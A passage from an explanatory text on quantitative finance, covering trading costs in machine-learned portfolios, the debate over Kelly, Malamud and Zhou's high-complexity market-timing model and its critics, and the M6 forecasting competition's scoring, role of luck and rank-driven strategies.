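Trading costs can also erase the gains from trading monthly in large companies. Jensen and colleagues tested machine-learned forecasts from 1981 to 2020 for companies above the median size on the New York Stock Exchange. They assumed a fund that grew with the market to 10 billion dollars by 2020. A portfolio that balanced forecast returns against risk but ignored costs had a gross Sharpe ratio of 2.00, yet it lost money after price impact. An ordinary ranked portfolio was also impractical at that size.

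The forecasts relied heavily on signals that fade quickly, such as last month's return. Jensen and colleagues therefore trained a model to choose the portfolio's weights directly, maximising the investor's utility after costs. Each month the portfolio moves only part of the way to a target, so a signal has to last for some time to be useful. Measures of a company's cheapness and quality became more important than last month's return. Results after costs were still worse for larger investors, who either pay more in price impact or give up profitable trades to avoid it.

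Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Hierarchical Multi-Task Learning with Liquidity-Aware Signals for Stock Forecasting* that limits on trade size can matter even when the forecasts are already fixed. They trained a neural network to forecast the return, trading volume and volatility of each share in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. Each day's return forecasts cover the period from the next day's close to the following close, which gives the investor time to trade. They backtested daily long-short portfolios, built from the top and bottom tenths of shares, from January 2017 to August 2020.

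Each side had 1 billion yuan. Every trade cost 10 basis points, and the investor could trade no more than 2 percent of a stock's trading value that day. A tenth of the index is 30 stocks, so an equal position in each would be about 33 million yuan. The investor could buy that much in one day only if the stock's trading value was at least 1.7 billion yuan.

Yang and colleagues compared equal weights with a rule that gives more money to shares with high forecast volume and, to a lesser extent, low forecast volatility:

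| Measure | Equal weights | Weights based on volume and volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Annual return | 3.99% | 10.01% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.22 | 1.86 |
| Maximum drawdown | 3.73% | 4.94% |
| Calmar ratio | 1.07 | 2.03 |
| Turnover | 20.73% | 24.98% |

Both portfolios used the same return forecasts, so the difference in returns came from how much money the investor could put into each share. An equal-weighted portfolio would put the same amount into thinly and heavily traded shares, but the limit prevents this. Volatility was higher under the second rule, at about 5.4 percent compared with 3.3 percent, which is consistent with more of the money being invested.

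The advantage is probably smaller than it looks in the table. The rule has a setting for how much volatility counts relative to volume. Yang and colleagues tried nine values in the same backtest and featured the one with the highest return. At the other end of the range, with most of the emphasis on volatility, the annual return was 2.62 percent and the Sharpe ratio was 1.10, both worse than with equal weights.

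## A market-timing model whose Sharpe ratio and forecast accuracy disagree

A market-timing model forecasts the return on the whole stock market, and an investor uses the forecast to decide how much stock to hold each month. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2022, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024), Kelly, Malamud and Zhou built such a model with as many as 12,000 predictors and trained it on as few as 12 months of data. By the usual rules of statistics, a model with so many more predictors than observations should fail. Most versions did forecast badly, with an R² well below zero, yet the most complex ones had Sharpe ratios above 0.4 and a significant alpha. Critics have since reproduced the profit, but they attribute it to something much simpler than the model.

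### Twelve returns and 12,000 predictors

The model starts with 15 predictor variables. Fourteen come from a well-known list by Goyal and Welch, including the dividend yield, the Treasury bill rate and inflation, and the fifteenth is the previous month's market return. The data are monthly and run from 1926 to 2020. The researchers divide each market return by the standard deviation of returns over the preceding year, so that calm and turbulent periods count about equally.

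They then turn the 15 variables into thousands of new ones, called random Fourier features. For each pair of features, a computer draws 15 random weights, multiplies each variable by its weight, adds up the products and doubles the sum. The sine and cosine of the result are the two features. Suppose there were only two variables, with values of 0.5 and −1.0, and the weights were 0.3 and 0.8. The sum would be 0.15 − 0.80 = −0.65, which doubles to −1.3, and the features would be −0.96 and 0.27. Six thousand sets of weights give 12,000 features. A linear regression on these features can fit curved relationships between the original variables and returns, although the features contain no new data.

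Each month the researchers regress the last 12 returns on the features. Infinitely many sets of 12,000 coefficients fit 12 returns perfectly, so the researchers use ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty, z, on the sum of the squared coefficients. When z is almost zero, the method is called ridgeless regression and gives the smallest coefficients that fit every return exactly. A larger z makes the coefficients smaller and the fit looser.

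The forecast for the next month also serves as the position:

timing return = forecast × market return

The investor holds 0.2 units of the market when the forecast is 0.2 and shorts 0.1 units when it is -0.1. The 12-month window then moves forward one month. Because the features are random, the researchers repeat the exercise with 1,000 sets of weights and average the performance figures.

### What more features did

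With up to about 12 features, each addition raises the average timing return but also makes the forecasts more erratic. Near 12, where the regression can only just fit the 12 returns perfectly, the coefficients become huge. R² collapses, and with a small penalty the Sharpe ratio dips. Beyond 12, many choices of coefficients fit perfectly, and the smallest coefficients that do so shrink as features are added, making the forecasts less erratic. R² recovers, and with a large penalty it ends slightly above zero. The average timing return holds steady or keeps rising, and the Sharpe ratio climbs above 0.4. According to *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025), which follows the same procedure, the gains stop at about 50 features per month of training data.

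Kelly and colleagues compare the largest model with a linear regression on the original 15 variables. The information ratio in the table is alpha divided by the standard deviation of the errors from the regression that estimates alpha, and the last column shows how many standard errors alpha is from zero.

| Training window and model | R² (%) | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio against the market | Alpha (standard errors) |
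|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, linear, almost no penalty | -9,764 | -0.11 | -0.16 | -1.6 |
| 12 months, linear, large penalty | -3.8 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 3.1 |
| 12 months, 12,000 features, large penalty | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 2.9 |
| 120 months, linear, large penalty | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| 120 months, 12,000 features, large penalty | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 2.2 |

In the second and third rows, R² differs by more than four percentage points, but the Sharpe ratios are almost equal. The complex model still has a significant alpha against the linear model, and its worst monthly loss was 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 2.4 for the linear model. The complex model also rarely bet on a falling market, and it cut its position ahead of 14 of the 15 recessions in the test. Its average return was about half as large after 1975 as before.

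Kelly and colleagues explain these results by arguing that nobody knows the true relationship between the variables and returns, so every model is an approximation, and adding features makes the approximation closer. They prove that, under certain assumptions and with the best penalty, this benefit outweighs the added error from estimating more coefficients. A small model with exactly the right form would do better than a large one, but they argue that no model of returns is exactly right.

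### The right sign and the wrong size

Here are two months of market returns with two sets of forecasts, one ten times the other:

| Market return (%) | Smaller forecast (%) | Larger forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 |
| -1 | -1 | -10 |

Relative to a forecast of zero, the smaller forecasts have an R² of 1 − 1/5 = 0.80 and the larger ones have an R² of 1 − 145/5 = −28. An investor using either set buys in the first month, shorts in the second, and makes money in both. The larger forecasts lead to positions ten times as big, which leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged.

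Kelly and colleagues make the same point algebraically. When the forecast is also the position, the mean squared error equals

average squared market return − 2 × average timing return + average squared position

A profitable strategy therefore has a negative R² whenever its average squared position is more than twice its average timing return. For the larger forecasts, these averages are 100 and 15.

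The example is a favorable case because both forecasts are too large by the same factor. When the factor varies from month to month, a few enormous positions can dominate the record, as happened with the linear model with almost no penalty, which lost 98 standard deviations in its worst month. A model with a negative R² can still make money, but the negative R² can also be a sign that its positions are too risky.

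### Campbell and Thompson's formula

The formula by Campbell and Thompson (2008), which Gu and colleagues used for their market-timing results, seems to rule out such a conflict, because the Sharpe ratio it gives rises and falls with R²:

new ratio = √((old ratio² + R²) ÷ (1 − R²))

An investor who dislikes variance holds an amount proportional to the expected return divided by the variance, so her expected profit is proportional to the squared Sharpe ratio. A forecast that varies over time adds its own variance to the average squared expected return, which gives the R² in the formula's numerator. It also explains part of the variance of returns, which leaves 1 − R² in the denominator.

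Suppose the market's monthly Sharpe ratio is again 0.147, but the forecast has an R² of 0.6 percent, like that of the complex model. The monthly ratio then rises to √((0.0217 + 0.006) ÷ 0.994) = 0.167, or 0.58 a year, and the investor's expected profit rises by 28 percent.

The formula uses an R² measured against a forecast that always equals the market's average return. It also assumes that the investor knows the true model, that the unexplained part of returns has constant variance, and that she can scale her position freely. Kelly and colleagues object mainly to the assumption that she knows the model, which amounts to having infinitely more data than coefficients. With an estimated model, R² can be negative because the forecasts are too large or too noisy, and the formula cannot separate those errors from a lack of information. In the example, an R² below about -2.2 percent would require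 the formula to take the square root of a negative number.

### Nagel's objection

In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Nagel (2025) accepts that the strategy made money in the historical data but denies that the model learned how to do so from its 12 months of training data. Kelly and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. Nagel, whom they name as their editor, had pointed out that a regression on slow-moving variables over a short window would behave like momentum, so they tested a standard 12-month momentum strategy and found that it did not explain their alpha. They also showed that the most influential variables were those that change most within a year, such as the previous month's market return.

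Nagel's case rests on a property of any ridgeless regression with more predictors than observations. Its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training window (the weights need not add up to one). The weights depend on how closely today's predictors resemble those of each earlier month. With thousands of random Fourier features, the similarity between two months is approximately

exp(−2 × squared distance)

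where the distance is between the two months' values of the 15 original variables. The forecast also adjusts for how similar the training months are to one another, but this formula determines the broad pattern.

With a century of data, this would be a sensible way to learn. The model would find past months that resembled the present, perhaps decades apart, and average the returns that followed. With 12 months of data, it can only use returns from the past year. Variables such as the dividend yield move slowly, so the most similar month is usually the latest one. The model therefore gives the most recent returns the largest weights, which makes it a momentum strategy.

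The weights also depend on volatility. Suppose the squared distance is 0.1 to last month and 0.5 to a month half a year ago, which gives similarities of 0.82 and 0.37. If the variables moved twice as much, the squared distances would be four times as large and the similarities would fall to 0.45 and 0.02. The model therefore takes smaller positions in turbulent times, which Nagel says is why it reduced its holdings before recessions.

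He wrote down a simple rule with the same two properties. It averages the last 12 market returns with weights that decline steadily from 12/78 for the latest to 1/78 for the oldest, then divides by the average variance of the 15 variables over the window. He compared this rule with the 12,000-feature ridgeless model on the real data and on two artificial versions:

| Data | Model's information ratio | Model's alpha (standard errors) | Rule's information ratio | Model's alpha after allowing for the rule (standard errors) |
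|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.26 | 2.4 | 0.39 | 0.9 |
| Returns that reverse | -0.19 | -1.8 | -0.43 | -0.6 |
| Scrambled predictors | 0.23 | 2.2 | 0.39 | 0.8 |

On the real data, the simple rule did better than the model and accounted for about two thirds of the model's alpha. The model's figures are slightly lower than in the original paper because Nagel did not divide returns by their past volatility. That division can create a little artificial predictability.

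For the test with reversals, he added a random shock with a standard deviation of 10 percent to each month's market return, then subtracted a fifth of that shock from the return in each of the next two months. A shock of +10 percent in March lowers the April and May returns by 2 percentage points each. In this market an investor should bet against recent returns. The model's positions still followed recent returns and lost money, even though the previous month's return was one of its variables.

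The loss is just under two standard errors from zero, so on its own it is modest evidence. The added shocks are also larger than the market's usual monthly swings, which would make it hard for any method to learn much from 12 returns. But a model that merely failed to learn should have earned about nothing or kept part of its original profit. We would expect a loss if the model always gives recent returns positive weights.

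Nagel scrambled the predictors by randomly flipping the sign of each variable's monthly surprise. This destroys most of the information the variables might contain about the direction of returns, but preserves their persistence and the timing of their volatile periods. The model's information ratio barely fell with the scrambled predictors.

Nagel also sees reason for doubt in Kelly and colleagues' own theory. In their illustration, an investor who knew the true model would have an R² of 17 percent, far above anything seen in the real market. Yet with ten predictors per observation, the strategy's Sharpe ratio is only about 0.05, or 0.17 a year if the observations are monthly. In the real market, which is much harder to forecast, the strategy had a ratio above 0.4 with up to 1,000 predictors per observation.

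### Kelly and Malamud's reply

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Malamud and Kelly (2025) respond that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or results. They circulated a first version before Nagel's paper appeared in August 2025, and another version that November.

One of their arguments rests on a placebo test. They replaced the 15 variables with artificial ones that were equally persistent but contained no information, and the model lost its forecasting power. If slow-moving variables and a short window were enough to produce the profit, the placebos should have produced it. Nagel answers that the placebos had constant volatility, so the test removed the volatility timing along with the information. His scrambled predictors keep the changes in volatility, and the model still makes the profit when it uses them.

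Nagel acknowledges that turbulence in interest rates and credit markets may itself be informative about future returns, and that a nonlinear model could in principle use it. The scrambled predictors still contain this information, so the test cannot rule out that the model used it. But the ridgeless model's weights depend only on the predictors, which weakens the claim that it learned. The weights are the same whether calm periods in the training window were followed by gains or losses.

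The strongest point in the reply is that Nagel found his rule with hindsight. Nobody had proposed it before the complex model existed, and he derived it by studying the model's positions, so Malamud and Kelly call it a "distillation" of the model. An investor in 1950 would have had no reason to divide a 12-month momentum signal by the variance of 15 economic variables. If a general method arrives at a profitable rule without anyone specifying it, that could count in the method's favour, since a rule that is simple to describe afterwards is not necessarily easy to find beforehand. Malamud and Kelly also argue that the predictors' volatility alone describes the model better than volatility combined with momentum.

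Two other critics questioned the averaging over random draws. Berk pointed out that no investor could have earned the average of 1,000 separate Sharpe ratios. Buncic averaged the forecasts before calculating performance, and the advantage of larger models disappeared. Malamud and Kelly reply that averaging the forecasts turns the small models into large ones, because a thousand models with two random features each contain 2,000 different features between them. This is a good answer to Buncic. For the largest models the issue hardly matters, because Nagel finds that different draws give almost the same weights.

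### The missing intercept

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, propose the market's average return over the same 12 months as a benchmark. Forecasters had used it as a standard of comparison long before this dispute, so nobody could say it was chosen with hindsight.

Their argument starts with the original regression, in which Kelly and colleagues neither included an intercept nor centred the features by subtracting each one's average. An intercept is a constant that lets the forecast equal the average return when the predictors are useless. Without one, an uncentred feature that barely changes over 12 months can serve the same purpose. If the feature stays near 0.8 while returns average 0.16, a coefficient of 0.2 reproduces the average (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16). The model then appears to be using a predictor when it is only repeating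 the recent average.

Malamud and Kelly defended the omission on the grounds that the average monthly return, 0.007, is close to zero. Guo and colleagues reply that the regressions use returns divided by their volatility, and that these scaled returns average 0.16, five standard errors above zero.

They tested several versions of the model over 1931 to 2020. The table shows results for the 12,000-feature model with the penalty that Kelly and colleagues favoured:

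| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | Alpha against the market (standard errors) | Alpha after also allowing for the 12-month average (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.51 | | |
| 12-month average as the forecast | 0.43 | 2.70 | |
| Model as published | 0.46 | 3.02 | 1.81 |
| Model with an intercept | 0.45 | 2.91 | 1.16 |
| Model without an intercept, features centred | 0.12 | 1.15 | 1.14 |

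Centring the features without adding an intercept leaves the model unable to reproduce the 12-month average, and most of the profit disappears. Adding an intercept brings the profit back, but the 12,000 features then contribute almost nothing, and the model's returns have a correlation of 0.97 with those of the 12-month average.

The 12-month average explains much of the profit of the model as published, but may not explain all of it. The model's returns had a correlation of only 0.50 with those of the average, and its remaining alpha was 1.81 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Nagel's rule, however, had no significant alpha once Guo and colleagues controlled for the average, which greatly weakens the objection about hindsight.

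To test whether the predictors mattered at all, they also ran a bootstrap, which builds artificial data sets by resampling the real one. For each forecast, they kept the actual returns but replaced the predictor values with an equally long block from a random point in the sample. Returns from 1962 might therefore be paired with interest rates and dividend yields from 1988. They repeated this 100 times, using the version of the model with an intercept and choosing the penalty from past data each month.

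The Sharpe ratio was 0.43 with the real predictors and averaged 0.43 with predictors from the wrong dates. The middle 90 percent of the wrong-date results lay between 0.42 and 0.44. Alphas against the market were also about as large and as significant as with the real predictors. A researcher who looked only at alpha would have concluded that predictors from the wrong dates could time the market.

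Guo and colleagues also offer another explanation for the recovery in R² as features are added. In an idealised case where no feature has any predictive value, the ridgeless model's extra squared error is

variance of returns ÷ (features per observation − 1)

With two features per observation, the extra error equals the whole variance of returns. It falls to about 2 percent of the variance with 50 features per observation and 0.1 percent with 1,000. Forecasts improve steadily as features are added beyond the point of perfect fit, even when there is nothing to learn, because the coefficients shrink towards zero and the forecast towards the average. This looks the same as the improvement in accuracy that Kelly and colleagues cite in support of their theory, but it doesn't explain the timing profit, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the 12-month average.

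### A benchmark that includes the simple rule

The profit was out-of-sample in the sense that every forecast used only earlier data. This rules out look-ahead bias in the forecasts, but it doesn't show which part of the model produced the profit. A researcher can test this by adding a second benchmark, the simplest rule the model might be reproducing, and by running the model on predictors that cannot contain information about returns.

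The model must still be compared with buying and holding, and the two measures of success can disagree here too. In the slides *The Virtue of Complexity* (2022), Kelly reported that the strategy's Sharpe ratio was nearly double that of buying and holding. Guo and colleagues reported a ratio of 0.51 for the market, higher than that of every version of the model. The gap was wider from 1975 to 2020, with 0.56 for the market and 0.39 for the model as published. None of the nine S&P 500 timing strategies that Barendse and Cheng tested significantly beat the index either.

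A strategy can have a lower Sharpe ratio than the market and still a positive alpha, because its gains and losses often come at different times from the market's. It may then be useful as an addition to an index fund even if it would be a poor replacement. The best possible mix of the two has the Sharpe ratio

√(market's Sharpe ratio² + strategy's information ratio²)

The best mix of the market and the complex model would have had a Sharpe ratio of 0.57, based on a Sharpe ratio of 0.51 for the market and Nagel's information ratio of 0.255 for the model. Combining the market with Nagel's simple rule instead, which had an information ratio of 0.388, would have given a Sharpe ratio of 0.64. These figures are rough, because the two studies scaled returns differently and the best mix can be known only in hindsight. If an investor already held both the market and the simple rule, the complex model's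 remaining information ratio would have been 0.10, and adding it would have raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.64 to 0.65.

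## The M6 competition, which scored forecasts and portfolios separately

The M6 competition took place live, unlike the backtests in the last three cases. Twelve times between March 2022 and February 2023, teams forecast how 100 assets would perform over the next four weeks and chose a portfolio from them. The organisers scored the forecasts and the portfolios separately, and found almost no relation between the two scores.

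### The rules

*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes the design and results. The assets were shares in 50 S&P 500 companies and 50 exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares. Some funds held shares from one country or industry, while others held bonds, gold or silver.

Before each round, a team estimated the probability that each asset's return over the next four weeks would rank in each fifth of the field. It also gave every asset a portfolio weight, positive to buy it and negative to sell it short. Ignoring minus signs, the weights had to add up to between 25 and 100 percent, and any remaining money earned nothing. There were no trading costs. If a team submitted nothing new, the organisers reused its latest entry.

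The prizes totalled 300,000 dollars and went to the best forecasts, the best portfolios and the best average of a team's two ranks, which the organisers called the duathlon. Of the 226 teams that entered, 163 took part from the first round.

### Scoring one asset

The organisers used the ranked probability score, which compares running totals of the probabilities with running totals of the outcome. Here is a forecast for an asset that ended up in the fourth fifth, the second best:

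| | Lowest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Running total of probabilities | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Running total of outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 |

The score is the average of the squared differences, 0.30 ÷ 5 = 0.06. Zero is perfect, and higher scores are worse. If the asset had landed in the lowest fifth instead, the same forecast would have scored 0.38. Because the score uses running totals, a near miss raises it less than a distant one does.

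The forecasting benchmark gave every asset a probability of 0.2 of landing in each fifth. This forecast scores 0.24 for an asset in the lowest or highest fifth, 0.12 for one in the second or fourth, and 0.08 for one in the middle. Each fifth always contains 20 of the 100 assets, so the average is (0.24 + 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.12 + 0.24) ÷ 5 = 0.16, whatever the market does. Vilar (2024), in *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend*, calculates that picking a fifth at random for each asset and giving it a probability of 1 would do much worse, scoring 0.32 on average.

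### What a portfolio score of 26 means

For portfolios, the organisers used a measure they called the information ratio:

score = sum of daily log returns ÷ standard deviation of daily log returns

A log return is the natural logarithm of one plus the return, and adding up log returns allows for compounding. Despite its name, the measure does not subtract a benchmark's return. It is a Sharpe ratio with a riskless rate of zero and an unusual scale. The sum in the numerator grows with the number of days, but the standard deviation does not, so over T days the score is T times the daily Sharpe ratio. A conventional annual ratio is √252 times the daily one, which gives

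annual Sharpe ratio = score × √252 ÷ T

Twelve rounds of about 20 trading days make T about 240, so a full-year score has to be multiplied by 0.066 to annualise it. Makridakis and colleagues describe their scores as annualised, but the figures match the first formula.

| | M6 score | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Score exceeded by 1 percent of teams | 26.2 | 1.73 |
| Equal holding of all 100 assets (the benchmark) | 0.45 | 0.03 |
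| Average of the 148 teams with portfolios of their own | -3.4 | -0.23 |

Later papers use the same scale. *Single-stage portfolio optimization with automated machine learning for M6* (2025) reports a score of 5.045 for a new method tested on the competition's data, compared with 0.453 for the benchmark. A score of 5.045 is equivalent to a conventional Sharpe ratio of 0.33.

The logarithms penalise large daily moves slightly more than small ones, so smaller positions score better, which is not true of an ordinary Sharpe ratio. Staněk, who won the duathlon, kept his positions at the minimum size for this reason, as he describes in *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios* (2024). He puts the gain at about 0.07 per round for an equally weighted portfolio, or roughly 0.8 over twelve rounds, which is more than the benchmark's total score. A team could therefore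 have beaten the benchmark by putting a quarter of its money into the same 100 assets and leaving the rest idle.

### Few teams beat either benchmark

Of the 163 teams that took part throughout, 38 beat the forecasting benchmark, 47 beat the portfolio benchmark and 11 beat both. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the other, we would also expect about 11 teams to beat both (38 × 47 ÷ 163).

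The best forecasts scored 0.1565, only about 2 percent better than the benchmark of equal probabilities. The median team scored 0.162, and the mean score was 0.179 because some teams did very badly. Overconfidence was common even among the 38 teams that beat the benchmark. Outcomes they gave a probability above 0.3 happened less often than forecast. Averaging forecasts smooths out such extremes, and the average of all the teams' own forecasts beat the benchmark.

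The equal-weight benchmark portfolio returned about 0.5 percent over the year, while the 148 teams with their own portfolios lost 3.1 percent on average. No team beat the benchmark in all twelve rounds, but this is weak evidence against skill, since a team with a 70 percent chance of beating it in each round would beat it in all twelve only 1.4 percent of the time. One team beat it in eleven rounds, which is weak evidence of skill, since about 0.5 teams would be expected to do so in eleven or more if every team had an even chance in each round.

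Forecasting success was more persistent. Three teams beat the forecasting benchmark in every round, although with even chances the expected number would be 0.04.

Makridakis and colleagues then compared the two scores across the 138 teams that had submitted their own forecasts and found a correlation of 0.04. Their introduction also gives an R² of 0.099 between forecasting ranks and investment ranks, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.3, but only for "the top teams" rather than all 163. Among the top 20 percent of teams by duathlon rank, the correlation between the scores was 0.7, and among the top 5 percent it was 0.12. These figures are hard to interpret because a team with poor forecasts could reach the top of the duathlon only with a very good portfolio, so selecting teams this way changes the correlation even if the two skills are unrelated.

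### Forecasts of volatility

The forecasting score rewards knowledge that says nothing about which assets to buy. Imagine that half of the 100 assets are volatile and half are calm, with these true probabilities:

| | Lowest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile asset | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Calm asset | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

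A team that submits these probabilities will score 0.183 on average for the volatile assets and 0.127 for the calm ones, or 0.155 overall. That is better than the actual winner's 0.1565. But every asset is as likely to do well as to do badly, so the team has no reason to prefer one to another.

Volatility is much easier to forecast than direction, because volatile assets tend to stay volatile. Staněk, who finished fourth in forecasting, attributes that result entirely to predicting volatility. When his model gave an asset a high probability of landing in the highest fifth of returns, it usually gave the lowest fifth a high probability too. Before the competition he tried several ways to turn such forecasts into portfolios, but none passed his backtests.

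Vilar finished eighth in forecasting with a simple method. He combined the average rates at which shares and funds had landed in each fifth with the rates from each asset's own history. Most of his advantage came from the fact that shares landed in the outer fifths more often than funds did. He calls forecasting performance in M6 "largely non-actionable". The team that finished fifth also relied on volatility, according to *An adaptive volatility method for probabilistic forecasting and its application* (2023).

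Volatility forecasts can still help an investor size positions. They are also why the same few teams could beat the forecasting benchmark round after round without earning more.

### Portfolios that ignored the forecasts

Makridakis and colleagues also checked whether each team had put more money into the assets it expected to do well. Of the 136 teams they could classify, 59 showed a clearly positive relation, 19 a weak one, and 42 none. The other 16 tended to bet against their own forecasts. The two tasks had separate prizes, so teams had little reason to connect them.

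This explains only part of the result. Teams that followed their forecasts closely tended to have better portfolios than teams that ignored or contradicted theirs, but teams whose portfolios were only weakly related to their forecasts did about as well as the close followers. The close followers also included some of the worst forecasters. A team that forecast only volatility had no view on direction to follow.

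Poor control of risk also weakened the link. The organisers rebuilt the portfolios from the teams' forecasts, using a model of how volatile each asset was and how the assets moved together. They grouped the entries by information coefficient, calculated on ranks. The table gives the median ratio of return to risk in each group, on the conventional annual scale:

| Average information coefficient | Portfolio as submitted | Portfolio rebuilt with the risk model |
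|---|---|---|
| -0.24 | -1.4 | -3.2 |
| -0.08 | -0.8 | -1.4 |
| 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.08 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.22 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

Even the submitted portfolios did better when the forecasts ordered the assets roughly correctly. The information coefficient, which measures the accuracy of that order, is therefore much more closely related to profit than the ranked probability score is. The risk model improved the results of good forecasts and worsened those of bad ones.

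But nobody could have known in advance which group an entry would fall into. If teams ranked 100 independent assets at random, their information coefficients would have a standard deviation of 0.1. Real assets' returns are correlated, which widens the spread, so a team could reach 0.22 in one round by luck.

For the ten best forecasters, the risk model raised the average ratio from 0.23 to 0.87, but the median only from 0.37 to 0.50. The ten best investors had an average ratio of 2.05, which fell to 0.65 when the organisers rebuilt the portfolios from the investors' own forecasts. Most of the investors' profit therefore did not come from their forecasts, and Makridakis and colleagues suggest that luck played a part.

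### Old entries

Only 26 of the 163 teams submitted something new in every round, and 39 never changed their first entry. After six months, a volatility forecast may still be useful, but a view on which shares will rise probably is not. Reused entries could therefore have weakened the link between forecasts and profits.

All five prize winners in forecasting and four of the five in investment updated their entries every round. Across all teams, however, the number of updates had little correlation with performance. Rebuilding the ten best investors' portfolios from their own forecasts removed most of the profit, which also counts against frequent updating as an explanation for good results.

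### One year of luck

A Sharpe ratio estimated from one year of returns has a standard error of about 1. The M6 teams' ratios had a standard deviation of 0.65, so the typical difference between teams was no larger than the uncertainty in a single team's ratio. This comparison is rough because most teams bought many of the same assets and so shared much of their luck.

Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, tested whether all the teams could have had the same expected Sharpe ratio. The standard test allows for correlations between the portfolios, but its designers had applied it to 18 portfolios over eight years. When Staněk simulated 163 equally skilled teams over one year, the test wrongly found differences in skill every time.

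He corrected it by creating artificial competitions from the real entries. For each team and round, he gave all positions a 50 percent chance of being reversed together, so that purchases became short sales and short sales became purchases. This gives every team an expected ratio of zero, so any differences between teams are due to luck. In simulations with equally skilled teams, the corrected test at the 5 percent level found false differences 5.5 percent of the time.

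The p-value for the real competition was 0.926, meaning that about 93 percent of the artificial competitions had differences at least as large. This does not prove that all the teams were equally good, because the test considers all 163 together and, as Staněk acknowledges, could miss a few skilled ones.

He also simulated teams that chose their portfolios at random. In each round, every team bought 38 of the assets, shorted 33 and ignored the other 29. The simulation used the assets' actual returns during M6. Over 10,000 simulated competitions, the score that only 1 percent of teams exceeded averaged 29.8, compared with 26.2 in the real competition. Random choices can therefore produce scores as extreme as the best in M6. The simulation may exaggerate the role of luck somewhat, because teams with more short positions had more extreme ranks, and just under half of the simulated teams' positions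 were short, compared with about a quarter of the real teams' positions.

Even real skill would not have guaranteed a good rank. Staněk entered different kinds of contestant in simulated competitions against 162 random portfolios, this time with artificial returns based on long-run averages:

| Contestant | Expected annual Sharpe ratio | Chance of first place | Chance of top 10 | Chance of top 20 |
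|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random portfolio | 0.20 | 0.6% | 6.1% | 12.3% |
| Equal holding of all assets | 0.42 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 7.9% |
| Skilled forecaster | 0.78 | 1.5% | 14.6% | 26.9% |
| Very skilled forecaster | 1.21 | 6.8% | 31.7% | 46.4% |
| Contestant playing for first place | -0.45 | 1.9% | 8.8% | 12.6% |

The skilled forecaster's portfolio has almost twice the Sharpe ratio of the equally weighted portfolio, but would still finish outside the top 20 almost three-quarters of the time.

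### Winning by being different

The last contestant in the table expects to lose money, but is more likely to win than the skilled forecaster. The reason is easier to see in a simpler contest, where 99 contestants buy the market, one shorts it, and the market rises 60 percent of the time. The short seller has the worst expected return and comes last whenever the market rises, but comes first the other 40 percent of the time. The other 99 tie for first when the market rises, so each has about a 0.6 percent chance of winning if ties are broken at random.

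In M6, contestants could also adjust their portfolios as the ranking changed. Staněk worked backwards from the last round to find the mix of purchases and short sales that gave the best chance of finishing first. A contestant who is far behind should short more, because only a result unlike everyone else's can close the gap. A leader should mostly buy, as the others do, so that market moves affect rivals in much the same way. This strategy also makes finishing near the bottom much more likely.

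Staněk used a rougher version of the strategy in the competition. He bought all 100 assets in the first four rounds and shorted ten of them in the next three, while his rank slipped. In the eighth round he shorted everything. The equal holding lost about 7 percent that round, and he rose sharply in the ranking. He then bought all 100 for the last four rounds to protect his place, and finished sixth in the investment ranking. He attributes his rank mostly to chance, and estimates that the strategy could at best have raised his probability of a top-20 place from 12 to 19 percent.

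The same pattern appears across the competition. Teams with a smaller share of long positions than the median team took 24 of the 25 top-five places in the four quarterly rankings and the full-year one. Such teams were also more common at the bottom. Staněk (2025), in *M6 investment challenge*, the published version of the study, finds that teams with more short positions were more than eight times as likely to rank at the top. This held both in quarters when the equal holding gained and in quarters when it lost, so a falling market does not explain it. Staněk does not claim that all these teams were deliberately playing for rank, but some contestants said they were.

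Contestants could protect a lead in forecasting too. Shrish, who won the forecasting prize for the last quarter, submitted equal probabilities in its final round. This guaranteed a score of 0.16 for that round and a quarterly average of 0.1537, which, based on past results, was likely to be good enough to win.

### How to read a leaderboard

The top few contestants are more likely than the rest to have been lucky or to have taken unusual positions, so their methods are an unreliable guide to what works. Staněk recommends studying how a method or habit relates to results across the whole leaderboard. It also helps to compare the best score with the best from as many random portfolios as there were contestants, with the same returns available and a similar mix of long and short positions.

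Changing the prizes would probably not stop contestants from playing for rank. Staněk cites an experiment by Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler in which people adjusted their portfolios to their current rank just as much when no money depended on it. Schneider, Rankin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking M6 competitors*, accept that the M6 measures picked the competition's winners well, but argue that they leave crucial questions open for investors with longer-term goals.

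Organisers who want to know who forecasts best could build every contestant's portfolio by the same rule, as Makridakis and colleagues did afterwards with their risk model. That would remove tactical short selling and portfolios unconnected to the forecasts, although contestants could still skew their forecasts to stand out. Luck would still affect the results of a single year, as it does in live trading contests between language models. Makridakis and colleagues suggest that a competition of two to five years would be better. Even after five years, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio would be about 0.45, more than the difference of 0.36 between the skilled forecaster in Staněk's simulation and an equal holding of every asset.

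## Choosing the best of many simulated strategies

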